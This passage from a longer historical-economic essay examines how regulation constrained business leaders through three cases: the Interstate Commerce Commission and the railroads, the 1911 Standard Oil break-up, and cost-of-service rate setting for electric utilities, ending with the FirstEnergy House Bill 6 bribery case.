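Gordon (1986), in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, writes that the Commission had assumed for a decade that it could revise rates. But Justice Brewer, in the Court's opinion, quoted a July 1887 decision in which the Commission denied having any general power to make rates. The problem was therefore partly hostile judges and partly the vague law Congress had written.

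The second case concerned Troy, Alabama. Goods from the East passed through Troy on their way to Montgomery, 52 miles further on, yet the railroads charged more to deliver them to Troy. Shipping cotton the other way cost 47 cents per hundred pounds from Troy and 40 cents from Montgomery, although cotton from Montgomery on the Alabama Midland also passed through Troy. In August 1893 the Commission ordered the railroads to stop charging Troy more, and they ignored the order.

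In *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that competition between routes could make the circumstances of two journeys dissimilar, and so justify the higher charge for the shorter one, though it would not excuse every such charge. Railroads overcharged small towns largely because only the bigger ones had competing routes, so the exception still removed much of the rule's force. The Court also confirmed that railroads could introduce new evidence on appeal. According to Gordon, they began to hold evidence back until the case reached a court, which made a mockery of the Commission's hearings. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the decision went far to make the Commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

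Gordon finds that the Interstate Commerce Commission won only one of its appeals to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906. Landry and Stone's *The Trans-Missouri Case* also finds only one favourable ruling in roughly the Commission's first decade. That ruling was about whether the Sherman Antitrust Act applied to railroads, so it did little for the Commission's own statute. By the end of the 1890s, the Commission only monitored statistics and required companies to give notice of their charges, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (2006).

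### What Congress added

The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the ban on rebates. Executives lost the freedom to favour a shipper in secret, but many welcomed this because large shippers had been using their bargaining power to extract discounts. Strub reports that James Logan of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote the bill. The Act dropped imprisonment as a penalty and gave the Commission no power over the general level of rates.

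At hearings in the autumn of 1905, 484 of 675 business groups wanted a stronger Commission. The Hepburn Act of 1906 took more freedom away from railroad executives. When a shipper complained, the Commission could now set a maximum rate, and its order took effect unless the railroad persuaded a court to suspend it. Under the 1887 Act, the Commission had to go to court instead, and the railroad could carry on as before. The Hepburn Act also restricted railroads from carrying goods produced by companies they owned. According to dwkcommentaries' *President Theodore Roosevelt’s “Decoration Day” Speech About the Railroads*, Roosevelt said in May 1907 that the Act gave the Commission "absolute control" over railroad accounts, so executives also lost the freedom to keep their books in their own way.

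Strub considers the Hepburn Act almost useless in practice, since a shipper might go out of business before the courts finished reviewing an order. This seems too harsh, because the Supreme Court was becoming friendlier to the Commission. In January 1910 it ruled six to one for the Commission in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad Company*, a case about judicial review, according to Ballotpedia. Brewer, who had written the Maximum Freight Rate opinion, was the only dissenter.

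Later that year the Mann-Elkins Act let the Commission suspend a rate increase before it took effect and investigate rates without waiting for a complaint. Railroads now had to justify increases. Congress also deleted the words "substantially similar circumstances and conditions" from section 4, which undid the Alabama Midland decision. But the Act also set up a Commerce Court to review the Commission's work, and by Strub's account the court overturned the Commission in 27 of its first 30 cases. After the House impeached one of its judges for accepting favours from railroads, Congress abolished the court.

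Share prices suggest that the Commission had real authority by then. Between 1910 and 1917 it repeatedly refused to let railroads raise their rates despite rising costs. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, found that several of these refusals made railroad shares fall significantly relative to the market. Investors would hardly have sold if they had expected the companies to ignore the Commission, as railroads had in the 1890s. When the federal government took over the railroads in 1917, during the First World War, their shares rose sharply, which suggests that investors preferred even nationalisation to the Commission's control of rates.

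The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to private management under much tighter control. The Commission could now set minimum rates as well as maximum ones, which let it stop a price war like the one the New York Central had started. It had to set rates that would give the railroads as a group a fair return on the value of their property, at first 5.5%. Any company that earned more than 6% had to pay half of the excess into a public fund. Executives also needed the Commission's permission to build or abandon a line, issue shares or bonds, or take over another railroad. Pools became legal if the Commission approved them.

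### Did the railroads want to be regulated?

In a 1965 book, the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroad executives themselves wanted federal regulation because they could not keep their cartels together without it. If he was right, the 1887 Act is weak evidence that institutions can constrain business leaders, since it gave many railroad executives what they wanted.

Railroad executives' own statements support this view. Albert Fink, who organised railroad pools, wrote in 1876 that voluntary cooperation might fail and that the railroads might need government authority. In 1884 John P. Green, a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, told a House committee that most railroads would be delighted to have a commission set their rates if it guaranteed them 6% dividends. Dozens of railroad men testified to the Senate the following year, and all but one endorsed regulation at least in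 principle. These examples come from the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, in which the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard uses Kolko's account to argue against government intervention.

Rothbard also notes that the Commission's first chairman, Thomas Cooley, had worked as an arbitrator for Fink's pool. Another member, Aldace Walker, left in 1889 to run a new association of western railroads, which promised to hold rates up and report violators to the Commission. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who became president of the Union Pacific, had predicted that whatever bill Congress passed, "everything depends upon the men who, so to speak, are inside of it".

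But friendly commissioners did not give the railroads a working cartel. Rate wars wrecked Walker's association by the spring of 1889, and rates kept falling through the 1890s. The railroads had also asked Congress to legalise pools, but Congress banned them. Other historians credited different groups. Lee Benson emphasised New York merchants, who thought the railroads' rates put their city at a disadvantage, while Edward Purcell emphasised Pennsylvania's independent oil producers, who resented Standard Oil's rebates.

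Economists have tried to settle the matter with share prices. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that railroad shares rose significantly when the 1887 Act passed and fell when the courts weakened the Commission in the 1890s. This supports Kolko, because investors should have welcomed those rulings if the Commission had only been a burden to the railroads.

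Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, agreed that railroads gained but offered a different explanation. They studied monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 around the Wabash decision, which made a federal law likely, and the Commission's first steps in the spring of 1887. After allowing for the wider market and the economy, they estimated that the two events together raised the shares of southern railroads by 13.1%. Coal companies gained 15.8%, although they were railroad customers and many depended on short hauls.

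Section 4 could benefit both sides. Suppose several railroads compete to carry freight between two cities, and each also serves a small town with no other line. Each charges 47 cents to its town and 40 cents between the cities. To comply with section 4, a railroad can lower the town price, raise the city price, or do some of both. Raising the city price would normally lose customers to rivals, but the rivals are under the same pressure to raise theirs. Prices can therefore fall for the towns and rise between the cities without anyone enforcing a cartel, and the railroads earn more overall if they gain more from the higher city prices than they lose from the lower town prices.

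Gilligan and colleagues tested this against Kolko's explanation. If the Act helped railroads by strengthening cartels, the lines whose cartels had kept failing should have gained the most, but they did not. Railroads that already earned high returns, a sign of local monopoly, gained more. However, the comparison covered only five groups of railroads, so it can't rule out his explanation.

More recent work on prices is consistent with both explanations. Blonigen and Cristea (2013), in *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs*, estimated transport costs from differences in wheat prices between cities, using European cities as a control group. The Act did not change the average cost in America but made it much less volatile. They read this as a sign that the Act helped to stabilise cartel prices after a period of price wars.

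Kolko was probably right that many executives expected to benefit in 1887, and share prices suggest that they did benefit. His thesis is a poor fit for the years after 1910, when the Commission was costing shareholders money. The railroads' support for the 1887 Act did not give them lasting control of the Commission, but one industry is not enough evidence to explain how industries in general come to control their regulators.

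### Three dates compared

| Choice | 1880 | 1895 | 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates for a town with one railroad | Executive, within some state limits | Executive, after publishing them | Commission could set them |
| Secret rebates | Executive | Illegal, but still common | Illegal, with stronger enforcement |
| Starting a price war | Executive | Executive | Commission could set a minimum rate |
| Building or closing an interstate line | Executive and investors | Executive and investors | Commission had to approve |
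| Labour relations | Executive | Executive | Mostly executive |

Replacing a railroad's president in 1880 with someone who had different values could have changed what the railroad charged towns that had no other line, and which shippers got discounts. The president's values had less effect on rates between big cities, because competition pushed any president towards similar prices.

The replacement test gives almost the same result for 1895, although the law was very different. A president who thought it wrong to overcharge Troy could have obeyed the Commission's order, and one who didn't could ignore it at little risk. The law may have widened the gap between scrupulous and unscrupulous executives, because only the scrupulous ones gave anything up by obeying. Competition limited how long they could afford to obey. Strub writes that railroads broke the Commission's rules out of economic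 necessity during the depression that began in 1893, and a president who refused to give rebates would have risked losing traffic to rivals who gave them.

By 1925 a new railroad president's opinion of what Troy should pay mattered much less, because the Commission could overrule it. Leaders' values still mattered where Congress had given regulators little or no authority. The 1920 Act created a board to settle labour disputes, for example, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the board could not compel a railroad to comply. Daniel Willard of the Baltimore and Ohio worked with the unions in his repair shops, while the Pennsylvania Railroad refused to deal with the national unions and set up its own employee organisations.

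The Commission also had limited power over who controlled the railroads. In 1926 it rejected a plan by two brothers from Cleveland, Oris and Mantis Van Sweringen, to merge the railroads they controlled. The brothers kept control anyway, through holding companies that the 1920 Act did not cover.

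## Oil: breaking up the company and leaving the owner

Standard Oil's owners relied on a holding company a generation before the Van Sweringens did. The US Supreme Court dissolved it in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), a more drastic intervention than anything the Interstate Commerce Commission could attempt.

A government can act on a company's conduct, for example by banning secret discounts, or on its structure, by deciding which businesses may operate under common control. It can also act on the owner's personal power, which comes largely from wealth and can outlast any one company. The Court changed Standard Oil's structure and restricted its conduct, but John D. Rockefeller kept his shares.

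### How Rockefeller gained control

When Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870, it had at most a tenth of American oil refining, but by the end of the decade it had about 90%. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, attributes this rise more to railroad rebates than to any early advantage in efficiency, since a refinery much smaller than Standard could reach the lowest practical costs.

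The most aggressive rebate plan was the South Improvement Company of 1871–72. The railroads wanted to stop undercutting one another, so they planned to have a few large refiners divide the oil traffic among the railroads. In return, those refiners would get a rebate on their own shipments and a "drawback", a payment on their competitors' shipments. Suppose the published rate was $2 a barrel and the rebate and drawback were $1 each. A favoured refiner would pay $1 to ship a barrel, while an outsider would pay $2, of which $1 would go to the favoured refiner.

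Oil producers protested violently, and the railroads abandoned the plan before it took effect. But for several months it had looked likely to go ahead, and in that time Rockefeller persuaded most of the other Cleveland refiners to sell to him at prices they thought too low. Standard was then large enough to demand rebates without the plan.

The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, which argues that the Court decided the case wrongly, points out that railroads gave rebates to large shippers of many goods because they had heavy fixed costs and valued steady traffic. Standard also supplied its own tank cars. This reasonably explains a discount on Standard's own oil, but not why a railroad would pay Standard on shipments of another company's oil.

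Rockefeller also needed a legal way to run the companies he and his partners had bought. Ohio, like most states, did not let one corporation own shares in another. In January 1882 the shareholders of about 40 companies handed their shares to nine trustees, including Rockefeller, and received certificates entitling them to a portion of the combined profits. The trustees voted all the shares, so they could manage the legally separate companies as one business.

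Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to revoke Standard's charter because of this arrangement. Mark Hanna, a Republican boss in the state, wrote to Watson that the lawsuit was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson persisted and won in 1892, but the Ohio Supreme Court only ordered the company to leave the trust. The trustees responded by moving the shares of 64 companies into 20 others that they also controlled.

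Ohio went back to court in 1897. By then New Jersey allowed holding companies, and in 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey exchanged its shares for those of the other companies. The same small group still made up a majority of its directors. Ohio's courts had authority over an Ohio corporation, but Standard's owners could keep their control by moving it to another state.

### What the Supreme Court decided

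The Sherman Act of 1890 gave the federal government a law that applied across state lines, banning combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise interstate commerce. In November 1906 the government sued the companies, Rockefeller and six other individuals. The case produced about 12,000 pages of record.

Read literally, the Act banned every restraint of trade, which might have outlawed many ordinary business agreements. Chief Justice Edward White held that it banned only unreasonable restraints, an interpretation lawyers call the rule of reason. Size alone was therefore not an offence. White reasoned that putting the shares of so many companies into one corporation created a presumption that its owners meant to shut others out of the trade, and that their behaviour removed any doubt. For example, they had absorbed pipelines and other means of transport, and had given each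 subsidiary its own sales district so that the subsidiaries did not compete with each other.

White did not try to measure whether Standard had overcharged consumers. Overcharging would have been hard to show, because the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s. Standard may not deserve the credit for that drop, though, since Lamoreaux notes that people at the time attributed it to growing output from the oil fields.

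The US Supreme Court wrote that the remedy had to "neutralize" the power that the combination had unlawfully obtained. It also wrote that a fundamental purpose of the Act was "to protect, not to destroy, rights of property", and that judges could not impose penalties the law did not authorise. It therefore upheld an order with these main parts:

- The New Jersey company had to return the subsidiaries' shares to the shareholders entitled to them.
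- Until then it could not vote those shares or collect dividends on them.
- The separated companies and their shareholders could not recreate the combination by any other device.

The Court gave the company at least six months to comply, instead of the 30 days the lower court had allowed. It also lifted a temporary ban on the companies' interstate trade, because a sudden stop in oil supplies might have harmed the public.

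Under this order, someone who owned 10% of the New Jersey company would receive 10% of its holding in each subsidiary. The company became 34 companies, but on the first day the same people owned all of them. Justice Harlan, who had objected when the Court weakened the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1897, agreed with the dissolution but feared that the rule of reason would undermine it. He thought the opinion in effect allowed the successor companies to make agreements restraining trade, as long as the restraint was not "undue".

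### Was Standard's conduct predatory?

For decades, most people believed that Standard had ruined its competitors by selling below cost in their towns and raising prices once they were gone. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that this would have been irrational. Suppose Standard has 75% of a local market and the same costs per gallon as its rivals. If it cuts the price below cost, it sells three times as much as all of them together, so it loses about three times as much money. The rivals can close until the price recovers. Buying them out is cheaper and more permanent, and the monopoly profits start at once.

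McGee then searched the trial record and could not find "a single instance" in which predatory pricing had driven out a competing refiner or forced it to sell. He did find many purchases. By the government's count, Standard had acquired 223 businesses, including 123 refineries, and it dismantled at least 75 of the refineries.

Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, replied that McGee had never compared Standard's prices with its costs, the only way to show that it did not sell below cost, and had dismissed testimony too readily. A former Standard employee testified that in 1899 the company had driven an independent dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business after a year of rebates and price cuts. An employee still at Standard denied it, and McGee did not discuss it further. Leslie also cites the journalist Ida Tarbell, who reported that Standard's agents had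 threatened dealers in South Bend, Washington, saying they would not allow in another carload of a competitor's oil unless it sold for half its cost.

Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, went through the same trial record as McGee and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing. Wright (2013), in *What Would Predatory Pricing Law be without John McGee?*, defended McGee against the charge that he had distorted the law, but set aside the criticism of McGee's method. Leslie overreaches in one respect. He treats the 1911 decision as a holding against predatory pricing, but the words he quotes, "local price cutting", come from the Court's summary of the government's accusations.

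Standard probably did cut prices to punish some competitors, but it grew mainly by buying them, as the government concluded. McGee's logic explains well why a monopolist would prefer to buy its rivals. It explains less about how the monopolist gets a low price, and McGee left railroad rebates out of his inquiry. In Cleveland, the threat of the South Improvement scheme seems to have pushed rivals to sell at low prices, as a price war might have, but without the losses.

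This dispute affects how much of Standard's rise one can attribute to Rockefeller's values. Combining with rivals was profitable and the law did little to stop it, so another equally able refiner might well have tried it. But a more scrupulous owner could have refused to threaten dealers or plan to collect money on a competitor's freight.

Rockefeller withdrew from daily management around 1897 and left John Archbold, his top aide, in charge. Standard's conduct did not noticeably soften. According to Lamoreaux, a federal investigation found that the company kept receiving what amounted to rebates long after Congress banned them in 1887. The business may have rewarded such conduct whoever was in charge, or Archbold may have had values similar to Rockefeller's, having worked beside him for years.

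### What the break-up changed

Standard was losing market share before the Court ruled. Drillers had found large new oil fields far from its strongholds in Pennsylvania and Ohio, and companies such as Texaco and Gulf had grown up around them. By 1911 Standard's share of refining had fallen below 70%. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, found that the dissolution had no discernible effect on the industry's output or prices, because these newcomers were already weakening Standard's position. Crandall had consulted for Microsoft, which was then fighting a break-up order, but early evidence from the government also supports his finding.

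The Federal Trade Commission (1917) investigated gasoline prices and found that they had risen more than the cost of production. The successor companies had divided the country among themselves and were not competing. A fairly small group of investors still owned a majority of the shares in each one, so the companies had little reason to compete for one another's customers. For at least the first few years, common ownership undid much of what the Court had tried to achieve by separating the companies.

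The successors did eventually compete with one another. *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) traces how they expanded beyond their original territories between 1911 and 1961, by which time eight of them were among the country's 18 largest oil companies. It is hard to say how much of this the ruling caused, since the industry was also growing enormously, but a single holding company would have had no reason to let its subsidiaries enter one another's markets.

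The clearest early effect of the breakup was on technology. Around 1909 William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, developed thermal cracking, which extracts much more gasoline from each barrel of crude oil. His company asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to develop and install the process, but headquarters refused because it seemed too risky. The Indiana company went ahead after it became independent. *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011) reports that refiners used the Burton process to make 91 million barrels of gasoline between 1913 and 1920.

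This comes unusually close to a real replacement test, because the proposal stayed the same but different people made the final decision and decided differently. The difference was probably more in their judgement about risk than in their values. Scherer also found that the number of refining patents did not grow while Standard dominated the industry, but rose after the dissolution. That is weaker evidence, because the spread of cars was raising demand for gasoline at the same time, which gave inventors another reason to work on refining.

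### Rockefeller's fortune after the ruling

Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million when the Court ruled to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Theodore Roosevelt, whose administration had brought the case, joked that Wall Street must be praying for another dissolution.

The break-up itself should not be credited with tripling Rockefeller's fortune. Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004) found in *Titan Agonistes* that the major events of the antitrust case produced no statistically significant abnormal returns, which are gains or losses beyond what shareholders would have expected without those events. They concluded that investors thought the remedy would not work. Investors might instead have seen the ruling coming, since a lower court had ordered the dissolution in 1909, but this would not easily explain why they did not react to the other events.

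The Cato Institute reviews several explanations for the later rise in the shares' value. One is the growing demand for gasoline. Another is that investors had undervalued the old company, which published no annual reports and did not list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. None of the explanations has clear support, but Rockefeller benefited from the rise whatever its cause, because the Court had let him keep his shares. A break-up can end one firm's dominance without limiting what its owner does with the proceeds.

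### Where the money went

Rockefeller had been giving away large sums since long before 1911. He financed the new University of Chicago from 1890, founded an institute for medical research in New York in 1901, and set up the General Education Board in 1902. He added the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913. Over his lifetime he gave away more than $500 million.

Gifts of this size changed how institutions worked. The General Education Board offered medical schools large endowments if their clinical professors would give up private practice and teach full time. Johns Hopkins accepted such an offer in 1913, while Harvard turned one down. In the South, the board helped build up public schooling, but it worked within racial segregation and directed much of its early support for Black pupils towards vocational training. These choices about public services were contested, and voters could not remove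 the people who made them.

Henry Flagler, who founded Standard Oil with Rockefeller and was a defendant in the same case, used his fortune very differently, spending much of it on hotels and a railroad in Florida. So the owner's values made a large difference to where the money went. Of the five conditions, the one that failed here was reach. The Court had ample authority over Standard Oil, but Congress had not written the Sherman Act to control how rich people spend lawfully held wealth.

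Rockefeller still had less influence as a donor than as a monopolist. A medical school could refuse his money, as Harvard did, more easily than a small refiner could refuse to sell to him. He also delegated many decisions to Frederick Gates, the former Baptist minister who managed his giving. Rockefeller preferred homeopathic doctors, but Gates believed in laboratory medicine, and the money went mostly to the kind Gates favoured.

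Congress could have gained some control over the largest of these gifts. In 1910 Rockefeller's representatives asked Congress for a federal charter for the Rockefeller Foundation, while the antitrust case was still before the courts. To win over critics, they later offered to let a group of public officials and university presidents veto new trustees. The bill failed in the Senate, and in 1913 New York State granted the foundation a charter without that veto.

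## Electric utilities: setting prices by formula

The courts dealt with Standard Oil once and then left the successor companies to set their own prices. By contrast, American state commissions have decided what private power companies may charge since the early twentieth century, and they revisit the decision every few years. The argument's conditions mostly hold for this one choice. The law covers the price, the commission can enforce its order, and a utility generally needs approval before it charges customers more. Utilities are therefore the strongest case for the claim that institutions can stop a business leader's values from mattering.

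### Insull's bargain

Samuel Insull, who did more than almost anyone to build the American power industry, asked for this arrangement himself. He came from London in 1881 as Thomas Edison's secretary and took over a small Chicago power company in 1892. He came to think competition in electricity was wasteful because two companies in one district needed two sets of generators and wires, much of which stood idle for most of the day. In 1898, as president of the industry's trade association, he proposed that each company get an exclusive territory and, in return, let public bodies set its rates at cost plus a reasonable profit.

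Insull had good commercial reasons for this. Chicago's aldermen could grant franchises to new competitors, and reformers in many cities wanted the public to own the power company. A state commission would protect him from both. Investors would also lend more cheaply to a company that competitors couldn't undercut.

New York and Wisconsin gave commissions power over electric utilities in 1907, and most other states followed within about ten years. Illinois, Insull's state, passed its law in 1913. Some railroad executives had wanted regulation for similar reasons, but the utilities made a clearer exchange, giving up control over their prices in return for a legal monopoly.

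The commissions had authority only within their own states, but from 1912 Insull assembled holding companies that came to control utilities in about thirty states. Stacking one holding company on another let him do this with very little money. Suppose a power company has $100 million of assets, half financed by bonds and half by voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying just over half the shares, for about $25 million. If the holding company raises half of that sum by selling bonds and the other $12.5 million by selling voting shares, a second holding company can buy control of it for about $6.3 million. One more layer, financed the same way, cuts the cost of control to about $1.6 million. But bondholders in every layer must receive their interest before the top shareholders earn anything, so a modest fall in the power company's profits can ruin the companies above it.

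In 1930 Insull borrowed heavily to buy out Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who had been accumulating shares in his companies, and pledged shares as security. Share prices kept falling. In 1932 his main holding companies failed, his bankers made him resign, and many small investors lost their savings. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but juries acquitted him. The regulated power companies beneath the holding companies, including Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, mostly survived. The damage from Insull's determination to keep control occurred in the holding companies, which no state commission supervised.

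Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Interstate holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and get its approval to issue securities or buy other utilities. Each could generally keep one connected system of utilities and some closely related businesses, and had to sell the rest. The Act also banned the tallest pyramids of holding companies. Between 1938 and 1958, the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18. The Act limited owners' control much more than the Standard Oil ruling had, but it came 28 years after the first commissions and three years after the crash. Congress repealed it in 2005.

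### How a commission sets the price

Under cost-of-service regulation, a utility may collect its approved costs plus a set return on its investment. The commission works out the price in a rate case, a hearing rather like a trial, in which the company, consumer advocates and large customers present evidence. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. The company reports a year's operating costs, including fuel, wages, maintenance, taxes and depreciation. The commission strikes out any it considers unreasonable. Suppose it approves $300 million.
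2. The commission values the property that serves customers, such as power stations and wires, after subtracting past depreciation. This is the rate base. Suppose it comes to $1 billion.
3. The commission sets a rate of return high enough to attract lenders and shareholders. At 10%, the return is $100 million a year.
4. Costs and return add up to $400 million, the revenue the company needs.
5. The commission divides this by expected sales. If the company sells 10 million megawatt-hours, the average price is $40 per megawatt-hour. The commission then sets separate rates for households, shops and factories.

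The law and the owners leave a chief executive very little room to act on a personal view of a fair price. An executive who would like to charge $60 has to charge $40. One who thought that profits from electricity were immoral could ask the commission for $38, but this would cut the return to 8%, and the shareholders would probably look for a replacement.

But the commission fixes the price, not the profit. If managers save $10 million after the order takes effect, the company earns 11% until the next rate case. If a mild summer cuts sales by 5%, revenue falls by $20 million, and lower fuel bills make up only part of the loss. So executives still have a reason to run the company well, at least between cases.

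### What the executive still decides

Regulators make the final decision mostly on prices and on entry into new markets, according to *Regulatory Constraints on CEO Compensation* (Joskow, Rose and Shepard, 1993). Many utilities also need a certificate from the regulator before starting a major project. But the chief executive chooses which projects to propose and when, supervises construction, and plans any reorganisation or move into other businesses. A certificate does not guarantee that the utility can recover a project's cost from customers. When many nuclear plants ran far over budget, commissions refused to put the full cost into rates.

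These remaining choices can have large consequences. Two equally able executives might disagree about how much pollution is acceptable, so one might propose a coal plant and the other a cleaner, slightly more expensive alternative. The commission could reject either plan, but it usually judges only the plan it is given, and the plant may run for forty years. Environmental law reduces the difference in pollution but doesn't eliminate it. The formula would set a price in either case, but customers would breathe dirtier air if the coal plant were built.

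The formula also pushes all executives towards building. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, two American economists, published the standard analysis in 1962. Let K be the company's invested capital, s the return the commission allows, and r the return investors actually require. When the company earns exactly what the commission allows, its profit beyond the cost of capital is

(s − r) × K

so whenever s is higher than r, the owners gain from a larger K. If investors require 8% and the commission allows 10%, the utility in the example earns $20 million a year more than its investors need, and another $100 million of plant would add $2 million to that.

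Suppose demand on the hottest days is about to exceed supply. The company could pay factories $12 million a year to use less power on those days, or it could build a $100 million plant. The plant would cost customers $15 million a year, of which $10 million is the return and $5 million covers depreciation and upkeep. The payments are cheaper, but the company earns nothing on them because they are an operating cost, while building the plant would earn the owners their extra $2 million.

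Commissions can refuse wasteful projects, and the incentive reverses if the allowed return falls below what investors require. Economists who looked for the effect in utilities' accounts in the 1970s got conflicting results. Where the effect operates, a frugal executive and one who wants a bigger company have the same financial reason to choose the plant, so their values matter less, but customers pay $3 million a year more than they need to.

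### What utilities paid their chief executives

Executjobs with more discretion tend to pay more, so low pay at utilities might be a sign that commissions leave their executives little to decide. Joskow and colleagues compared the pay of about 2,000 chief executives at more than 1,000 American firms between 1970 and 1990, adjusting for firm size and performance and for the executive's age and experience. The heads of electric utilities earned only 30% to 50% as much as the average chief executive in an unregulated industry. Salaries and bonuses at railroads were only about 10% lower. Railroad regulators set rates for the industry as a whole and did not review each company's costs in the same detail.

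There are two possible explanations for this gap. Regulation may leave chief executives with less influence over results, making talented ones worth less to shareholders. Or regulators may hold pay down because voters resent large salaries. In one California rate case, Southern California Edison argued that "what is good for shareholders is also good for ratepayers". The commission disagreed and kept two-thirds of the cost of the company's executive bonus scheme out of the rates customers paid.

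Joskow and colleagues thought politics explained much of the gap. It was widest between 1975 and 1984, when regulation was strictest. Utilities faced more risk in those years, so a good manager should have been worth more to shareholders. If the gap existed because utility managers had less influence over results, it should have narrowed. The gap was also smaller at utilities whose parent company owned another business, even a financially trivial one. Owning such a business hardly changes the chief executive's job, but it puts the parent company partly outside the state commission's view.

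They also cited a study of 69 electric utilities in which chief executives earned 80% to 85% more than their vice presidents. The gap was similar at manufacturers. A company would have little reason to pay so much more for the top job if whoever held it had nothing important to decide.

Airline executives' pay is harder to explain. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, their executives had more to decide and regulators had less control over their pay, so either explanation predicts that pay would catch up with other industries. Instead, it fell further behind for most of the next decade. Joskow and colleagues suggested that politicians were still watching the airlines closely, and that big raises would have looked bad during layoffs. This is plausible, but it also shows how many things besides discretion affect pay.

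If the political explanation is mostly right, low pay is evidence that commissions also had authority over the chief executive's salary, but much weaker evidence that they had taken over the rest of the job. Shareholders' returns did vary across electric utilities, with a standard deviation of between 7% and 29% in a given year. For a utility of median size in 1990, two extra percentage points of return were worth $42 million to shareholders, while the median chief executive earned $503,000. Some of the variation in returns must have been luck, such as the weather or the price of fuel, and neither pay nor profit reveals much about an executive's values.

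### Who became a utility chief executive

The heads of electric and gas utilities differed somewhat from other chief executives. *Chief Executive Officer Careers in Regulated Environments* (Hadlock, Lee and Parrino, 2002) found that they were older when they took the job, came from less prestigious universities and were more likely to have a legal background. Companies seemed to value experience with regulators when they chose a chief executive. Founders made up 8% of the observations in the study of pay, but only four of them ran regulated companies.

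Boards still replaced utility chief executives, and Hadlock and colleagues found that these departures were at least as sensitive to the company's share performance as departures at unregulated firms. They found no convincing evidence that utility chiefs stayed longer. This suggests that directors thought the chief executive could affect results even when a formula set prices, or at least that they wanted someone to blame. However, utility chiefs were less likely to be openly dismissed, and less likely to be replaced by someone from outside the company.

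So the fifth condition, replaceability, seems to have held at utilities about as well as elsewhere. But a board that replaces an executive after the share price falls is protecting shareholders, and might keep one who pollutes heavily but earns a good return. The preference for insiders matters more for the replacement test. If most candidates are lawyers or managers who have spent their careers dealing with the same commission, one successor will probably behave much like another, though that would be filtering, in Mukunda's sense, rather than neutralising.

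### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

A commission can hold prices to the formula only if its members are honest and legislators do not override them. FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, Ohio, undermined both conditions.

S&P Global reports that FirstEnergy admitted wiring $4.3 million in January 2019 to a company owned by Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist. Soon afterward, Ohio's governor made Randazzo chairman of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), which regulated FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy was also financing a $60 million scheme run by Larry Householder, a Republican who became speaker of the Ohio House. Householder used the money to elect allies and pass House Bill 6, a 2019 law that gave $1 billion to two nuclear plants affiliated with FirstEnergy. He then used it to defeat a campaign to repeal the law. Customers would have paid the $1 billion subsidy regardless of the outcome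 of any rate case.

In March 2023, a federal jury convicted Householder and the lobbyist Matt Borges, a former chairman of the state Republican Party. Householder received a 20-year sentence and Borges received five years. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld both convictions in May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker's and lobbyist's convictions* (2026). The US Supreme Court declined to hear their cases on 27 April 2026.

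The executives' cases have moved more slowly. FirstEnergy fired its chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, in October 2020. Ohio prosecutors allege that the two men bribed Randazzo, which both deny. Randazzo died by suicide in 2024 while facing charges. The state's trial of Jones and Dowling ended in March 2026 with a deadlocked jury. According to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026), one sticking point was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when the money arrived, since the governor had not yet appointed him. A grand jury indicted the two men again in June, on 22 counts in all. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026), the state's new attorney general expected in late July that the retrial would begin in the autumn. Jones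 and Dowling also face federal charges, but that case had no trial date as of June.

FirstEnergy paid a $230 million fine under a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, and a $100 million civil penalty to the SEC. In November 2025 PUCO (2025) found that FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities had broken state law and the commission's rules, and ordered them to pay about $250 million. A later settlement replaced that order. It returned $249 million to customers and added $20 million to help poorer households with their bills, according to News 5 Cleveland's *PUCO approves settlement returning $249 million to FirstEnergy customers*.

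These payments come to about $600 million. Legislators revoked the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but the law also subsidised two coal plants from the 1950s and gutted Ohio's clean energy standards. Canary Media's *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case* estimates that the law still cost customers about half a billion dollars. The institutions eventually responded, but the customers' refund covered only about half of that cost.

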